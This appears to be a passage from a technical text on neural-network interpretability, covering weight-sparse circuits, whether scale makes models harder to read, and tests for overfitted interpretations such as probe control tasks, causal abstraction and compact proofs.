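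Gao and colleagues limit these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They begin with a dense model and gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron that would otherwise have 4,096 nonzero weights has about four.

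The models learn to predict Python code, using a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. One matrix stays dense, and it scores how likely each token is to follow any given token. It has about 4.2 million entries, but it is easy to understand because every entry is the same kind of score.

### Finding and counting a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because `.add` should follow the name of a set and `+=` the name of a string.

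For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads, writes or directs attention. They then trained the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Training follows a slope, which an on/off switch doesn't provide, so they used the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

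Mean ablation turns a node off by replacing its output with its average over the training text, rather than with zero. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input. It carries no information, but later layers may rely on that 5, so setting it to zero could damage the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation removes the variation across inputs and keeps the average.

The final measure is the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights that connect two nodes in the circuit. Gao and colleagues take the geometric mean over the tasks so one huge circuit doesn't dominate the average. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

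The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one of similar pretraining loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Switching off only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for it.

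Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly replicated the difference in circuit size on three tasks in ordinary English. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. Drori also disputes whether the pruned circuits, whatever their size, show what the full model does.

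The replication also shows that the count depends heavily on the pruning method. The circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about ten nodes when pruned nodes output zero, but around 100 with mean ablation. That difference is nearly as large as the one between sparse and dense models, so circuit sizes are comparable only between studies that prune the same way.

### The frontier and claim A

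Gao and colleagues then trained models with different widths and different numbers of nonzero weights, and plotted pretraining loss against circuit size. At a fixed width, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. The plot shows the tradeoff people usually have in mind and, unlike the DARPA chart, is based on measurements.

Making the models wider improved the whole curve of capability against circuit size. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a wider model predicted better and had smaller circuits. Whether this contradicts claim A (more complex models are harder to understand) depends on the measure of complexity.

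Suppose one model has a million nonzero weights out of 10 million, and a wider model with the same number of layers has a million out of 100 million. Recording which weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits for the first model and 8.1 million for the second. If storing the value of each nonzero weight takes another 16 bits, the totals are 20.7 million and 24.1 million.

| Measure | Change in the wider model |
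|---|---|
| Total parameters | Ten times as many |
| Nonzero weights | None |
| Description length in this code | 16% longer |
| Capacity of the class | At least as high |
| Nonzero weights per neuron | About a third as many |

Gao and colleagues note that the wider model is strictly more expressive, so its capacity can't be lower. If circuit size is a fair measure of difficulty, then claim A is false for total parameters, description length and capacity in this comparison. The number of nonzero weights didn't change, so it can't explain the improvement. But the number of connections at each neuron fell, so a reader who traces one behaviour at a time has fewer paths to follow from each node, even though the model is larger.

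At a fixed width, though, claim A holds for nonzero weights, since models with more nonzero weights had larger circuits. Training for longer also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger, without adding any parameters.

A wider model might have smaller circuits partly because it gives the pruning method more candidate circuits to choose from. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched tiny networks trained on logic gates for every circuit that could account for their behaviour. As the networks grew, the median number of circuits found rose from 38 to 910,000. The smallest of 910,000 candidates may well be smaller than the smallest of 38. This can't fully explain Gao and colleagues' results, because dense models have far more connections to choose from, yet their smallest circuits are larger.

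### The price in computing

The sparse models match the dense ones in loss only because they use far more computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much, for both training and use, as dense models of similar capability. Modern chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but the researchers think they will never be as efficient as dense ones.

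Requiring this kind of sparsity would therefore give a developer with a fixed budget a less capable model. Claim C (gaining accuracy means losing interpretability) holds for that developer because computing power is limited, although a model that is both accurate and sparse may well exist. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, a post about the work, Gao describes training an interpretable model from scratch as a downside that his team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

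The method also hasn't reached large models. Keeping circuits small beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The tasks studied are also much simpler than writing a working program. Gao and colleagues warn that even if the method worked on a more capable model, complex behaviour would produce enormous circuits, and some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

### What an edge count misses

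Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they also tried to understand three circuits by hand. They picked circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The best evidence that they understood a circuit comes from one that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In simplified form, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat.

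The researchers tested this prediction on the full model, which did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar capability. They could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above it. They could not have derived either test from an edge count alone.

Counting only the edges inside a circuit also ignores its connections to the rest of the model. The four main components for closing strings have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them, so someone could plausibly find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges in total, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

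The count also doesn't measure how hard each node is to explain. To test this, the researchers restricted every node in a circuit to two values, so that a reader would only need to know whether it was on or off. The results were noisy, but circuits from wider models generally tolerated this restriction better, so width helped on both measures. Circuits from sparser models tolerated it worse, even though they had fewer edges.

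### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what its weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore looked for a short description of when a single weight matters across all of a model's text. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write 100 short Python functions as candidate rules for picking out those places.

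To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They called this share the recovery. They then did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply, and called the share that came back the inverse. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse}),$$

and a weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes rules that succeed by covering nearly everything. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from". Keeping it only there restored all of the lost performance, and keeping it everywhere else restored none.

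Such rules can overfit, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each one on new text. In their strictest test, the average score over ten further samples must be reliably better than an uninterpretable weight's. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
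| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's rate is 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text but more than six times the dense model's on the strictest test, so most of the dense model's apparent successes depended on the particular text. The gap between the first and last rows is harder to interpret because one model was trained on Python and the other on a broad mixture of text.

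About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, so the difference in how many weights a reader can't explain is even larger. Out of every 100,000 weights, the sparse model has about 2,000 that are nonzero, and roughly 1,800 of those have no reliable rule, compared with about 98,500 in the dense model. This supports claim A when complexity means the number of nonzero weights, because the model with fewer nonzero weights also has a larger share of them that someone can describe.

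Still, most of the nonzero weights failed even in the best model. The rules mostly depend on a token and its neighbours, so some of these weights may follow patterns that the rules can't easily express, such as whether the text is inside an open string. Replacing the language model that wrote the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models. A rule also describes only where a weight matters, not what it contributes there.

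### Rewriting an ordinary model

If small circuits required special training, they would be of little use for existing models. Gao and colleagues began to address this problem by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

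Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They replace a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. If $h$ is the input to the matrix on a sample of text, the method looks for

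$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2$$

with a fixed number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$ combined. Finding the best pair is NP-hard, so they use an approximate method. They then rank the units by their effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and mean-ablate the rest.

Yan and colleagues compared circuits from different methods only when the replacements' losses before pruning were within 0.001 of each other, because otherwise a method could get a small circuit by simplifying the model first. Their circuits needed fewer edges than those of the main alternatives for the same performance, and their method used less than 1% as much data. As a control, they also factorised the matrices exactly but without zeros. One such matrix in GPT-2 Small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so each unit of a dense factorisation has 3,840 connections, and a circuit of ten units has 38,400 edges.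 The advantage in edges therefore came from the zeros rather than from splitting the matrix into units.

The largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters, far more than Gao and colleagues' models. But they replaced only one of its matrices, so the circuit covers one step of the computation. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices, and then had to adjust the nonzero values to stop errors from accumulating. If the method works as well across whole large models, developers could get smaller circuits without the enormous amount of compute that sparse training requires. These circuits would compute almost the same function as the original model, written in a different form.

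### Whether scale makes ordinary networks harder to read

In the sparse models, extra width helped when the number of connections stayed fixed. Ordinary models gain connections as they get wider, so this result may not apply to them. *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports an early conjecture that scale would help for a while anyway. Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of neural networks, called Hubinger's account of his views "pretty accurate".

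In Olah's curve, interpretability falls, rises and falls again as models become more powerful. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they can't represent the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. More powerful models form crisper concepts, but at roughly human performance they begin to use concepts that are crisp but alien to people. Olah expected people to be able to learn some of these, with increasing effort.

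His evidence for the rising part was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. Daniel Filan, in a later review posted under Hubinger's essay, found this evidence weak because nobody had worked out how the networks built their concepts, even though the concepts looked human. A network could also use familiar concepts in a form that is hard to recover, just as neuroscientists struggle to find a person's concepts in the brain's wiring.

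Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested part of the conjecture with human participants. They chose nine image classifiers, with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and training sets of about a million to 400 million images, and picked about 84 units at random from each. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers.

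People shown real photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores did not improve with larger models or larger training sets, and the newest designs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate a unit, scores tended to fall as the models became more accurate. The 80% figure also overstates how interpretable all of the models are, because it comes from pairs of images at opposite extremes, and scores dropped sharply when the pairs were more alike.

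GoogLeNet is also called InceptionV1, so the study starts where Olah's example ends. It counts against his expectation that interpretability would keep improving after InceptionV1, but doesn't test whether it improved between AlexNet and InceptionV1. In one case, training made more difference than size. With synthetic images, people understood a ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading inputs significantly better than an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits Gao and colleagues' results, where extra width helped in models whose training kept connections scarce.

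The best-known early evidence for language models comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what activates a neuron and then to predict the neuron's activity from that explanation. The predictions generally became less accurate as the model under study got larger. Neurons in larger models may be harder to explain, or they may only have been harder for GPT-4 to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rates rose with stronger language models, so the decline found with GPT-4 may not hold for a better explainer.

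Many researchers had stopped using neurons as units of explanation and instead trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activity as a few active features at a time. In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons give an equally sparse description, and they used neurons to trace circuits directly. They compared two ways of describing the same model, so their result doesn't show whether the neurons of a larger model are harder to understand.

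## Testing whether an interpretation has overfitted

A researcher looking for a circuit has a great many candidates to choose from, and with enough of them, one may match the network on every tested input by luck. A learner that picks a rule from a large function class runs the same risk. We can therefore treat the search for an interpretation as a learning problem in which the network supplies the labels:

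| Learning a model | Interpreting a network |
|---|---|
| Function class | The candidate interpretations |
| Training examples | The tested inputs and interventions, with the network's responses |
| Training error | Disagreement with the network on those tests |
| Error on new data | Disagreement with the network on new tests |

### How many candidates the tests can handle

Suppose a researcher fixes a list of $N$ candidate circuits before testing and runs them all on $m$ random inputs. Let $\hat D(c)$ be the share of those inputs on which circuit $c$ and the network give different answers, and $D(c)$ the probability that they differ on a new input. If we give each circuit an equal share $\delta/N$ of the failure probability in the Occam bound, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate satisfies

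$$D(c) \le \hat D(c) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a circuit that agrees with the network on every test, the earlier bound for papaya rules with no training errors gives a better guarantee, $D(c) \le (\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/m$. With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| Candidates | Added to the disagreement on the tests | Disagreement after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
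| 1 | 1.2 points | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 0.10% |
| $2^{100}$ | 6.0 points | 0.72% |

If a researcher searches all $2^{100}$ subsets of a network's 100 components and picks a circuit that is wrong on 3% of the tests, it is wrong on at most 9% of new inputs. But a network with a million connections has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ subsets of connections, and for that many candidates the bound exceeds 100%. Limiting the size of the circuit tightens the bound, which is a reason to prefer small circuits even if nobody intends to read them. If the researcher considers only circuits with nine connections, the bound is 7.6 points above the error rate on the tests, compared with 63 points for circuits with 1,000 connections.

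The researcher can also test the chosen circuit on 10,000 inputs held out until the search is over. The first row of the table then applies, no matter how many circuits the search considered, unless the researcher adjusts the circuit after seeing the results and tests it again on the same inputs.

These guarantees assume that the tests are independent draws from the inputs that matter. Ten thousand sentences made by putting different names into ten templates cover only ten sentence structures. Distribution shift is a bigger problem. If a circuit disagrees with the network on the longest 1% of inputs, it is always wrong for someone who uses the network only on inputs of that length. Similarly, a circuit that passes when researchers replace a neuron's output with its average may fail when they replace it with zero.

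### Probes that memorise words

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations (the numbers its units produce) to predict a property of the input. If a probe can identify parts of speech, the network may represent them, or the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough data.

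To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such a control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results were:

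| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points higher at memorising random labels. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, didn't make the larger probe more selective, meaning it didn't widen the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on random labels. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

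Like Rademacher complexity, the control task measures how well a class can fit random labels. But Hewitt and Liang scored their probes on new sentences in which most of the words had appeared in the training data, so a probe that had memorised the vocabulary still did well. A small generalisation gap is therefore not enough to show that a probe reveals something about the network.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower on the first, 26.0 to 31.4. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

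*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere, and the best possible model only memorises labels. Selectivity can also contradict other evidence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's prompting method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although a separate experiment suggested the opposite.

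A control is more informative if it targets the shortcut that a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Copying works more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another.

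Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, urges researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from such a result. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens.

### Maps that do the network's work

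Causal abstraction uses such changes to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". One possible algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

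To test this, a researcher runs the network on two sentences, one in which the first person gives and one in which the second does. She then copies the part of the internal state that supposedly holds the record from one run into the other. If the network uses the algorithm, its prediction should switch to the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that give the expected result.

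The network may spread the record over many neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map. This is a reversible function that rewrites the activations so that the record sits in a fixed group of coordinates. They swap those coordinates and then invert the map to recover ordinary activations. The map is part of the interpretation, and the researcher chooses the class it comes from, such as linear maps.

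Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

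The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complex map can look up which sentence produced them, calculate what the algorithm would record, and write that in the chosen coordinates. Swapping the record creates a combination that no real sentence produces, such as "the first person gives" together with a sentence in which the second person does. The map can turn this combination back into any activations that give the output the algorithm requires, so the network passes every test, whatever algorithm it originally used.

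The theorem only shows that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues found that training can produce similar ones. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learned to name the right person, but with a flexible map, untrained models of every size scored 100% on new sentences. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A network with random weights hasn't learned any such algorithm, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

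The new sentences contained names that the map had seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a flexible map still scored 100% and a linear one did reasonably well. As with the probes, the first test was too similar to the training data to detect memorisation.

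Another of their experiments shows how the amount of data limits what a map can memorise. They used a small network that compares pairs of inputs, and tested an algorithm that stores the first input unchanged. With 1,000 training interventions, a flexible map scored over 99% on those interventions. With 1.28 million, it never scored above 55% even on its training data, where guessing would give about 50%.

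Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information. They advise using linear maps when we have reason to think the encoding is linear. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's score followed the model's performance through training. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Testing on new names is a useful safeguard for any class of maps because it doesn't assume a linear encoding.

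### Several explanations that all pass

More testing helps when a bad interpretation has passed by luck, but some interpretations conflict even though each passes every possible test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this with a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The tests can cover all four combinations of inputs.

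The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and the same way of simplifying the network, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In the small network, the search found:

- many circuits that each compute the function perfectly
- several consistent ways to interpret the neurons of a single circuit
- two different algorithms that both score 100% under interventions
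- several places in the network where each algorithm fits.

For example, one algorithm for "exclusive or" could check whether at least one input is true and then rule out the case where both are. Another could check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The outputs are the same but the intermediate steps differ, so the algorithms give different accounts of what the neurons represent.

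The bound for $N$ candidates can't be used to choose between these explanations, because it only limits how far a candidate's measured score can be from its true value, and here the scores are accurate. The Rashomon effect therefore applies to explanations as well as models. The networks in the study are tiny, so it is unclear how often the problem is this severe in language models.

Whether uniqueness matters depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. The paper suggests that researchers could stop requiring it and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. Suppose a network contains two copies of a computation, either of which can produce some behaviour on its own. Studying either copy is enough to predict the behaviour, but disabling only one won't stop it. Testing whether a circuit is necessary as well as sufficient, as Gao and colleagues did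 for their sparse models, would reveal the second copy.

### Proofs instead of samples

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, instead of estimating accuracy from a sample. They use an interpretation of the model to shorten the proof. Where the interpretation leaves out part of the model's behavior, they have to assume the worst case for that part. A good interpretation should therefore allow a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

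Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no separate layers of neurons, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. In the simple interpretation, the attention the head gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and the head copies the number it attends to.

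There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. Gross and colleagues compared this brute-force proof with 101 others that use the interpretation to different degrees. The main types are:

- The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If no single smaller number can mislead the model, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.
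- Sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to. They can then treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst case for the group.
- Some sub-cubic proofs go further and replace the table of attention scores for every pair of numbers with a simple approximation and an allowance for error.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Computer operations | Unexplained dimensions |
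|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic with approximate attention | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |

The last column counts how many more numbers it would take to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. Like capacity, the count describes a set of functions, here the ones the interpretation still allows.

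The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is only about 4.6 points lower. Even shorter proofs guarantee much less. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lower guarantees reflect what the interpretation or the proof leaves out.

Gross and colleagues also examined the quality of the interpretation separately from the length of the proof. The simple approximation fits the attention scores better in some of the 151 models than in others. For proofs of the same type, the guarantee was generally tighter for models where the approximation fitted better. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

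The guarantee also depends on how well someone writes the proof. Suppose one part of a model contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues use a method that groups such terms before taking the worst case, and without it the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. So a weak guarantee doesn't prove that an interpretation is poor.

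Proof length counts the operations a computer performs, so it doesn't measure readability either. A sub-cubic proof takes two million steps, more than anyone would read. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the models, although they confirmed some details, such as how little the last number affects the output directly.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced them, and cites later work on the approach by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Compact proofs are hard to use on larger models mainly because small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. A hundred errors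 of 0.01 each add up to 1 in the worst case, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of using the worst case. This could produce useful figures for larger models, but it would no longer be a proof.
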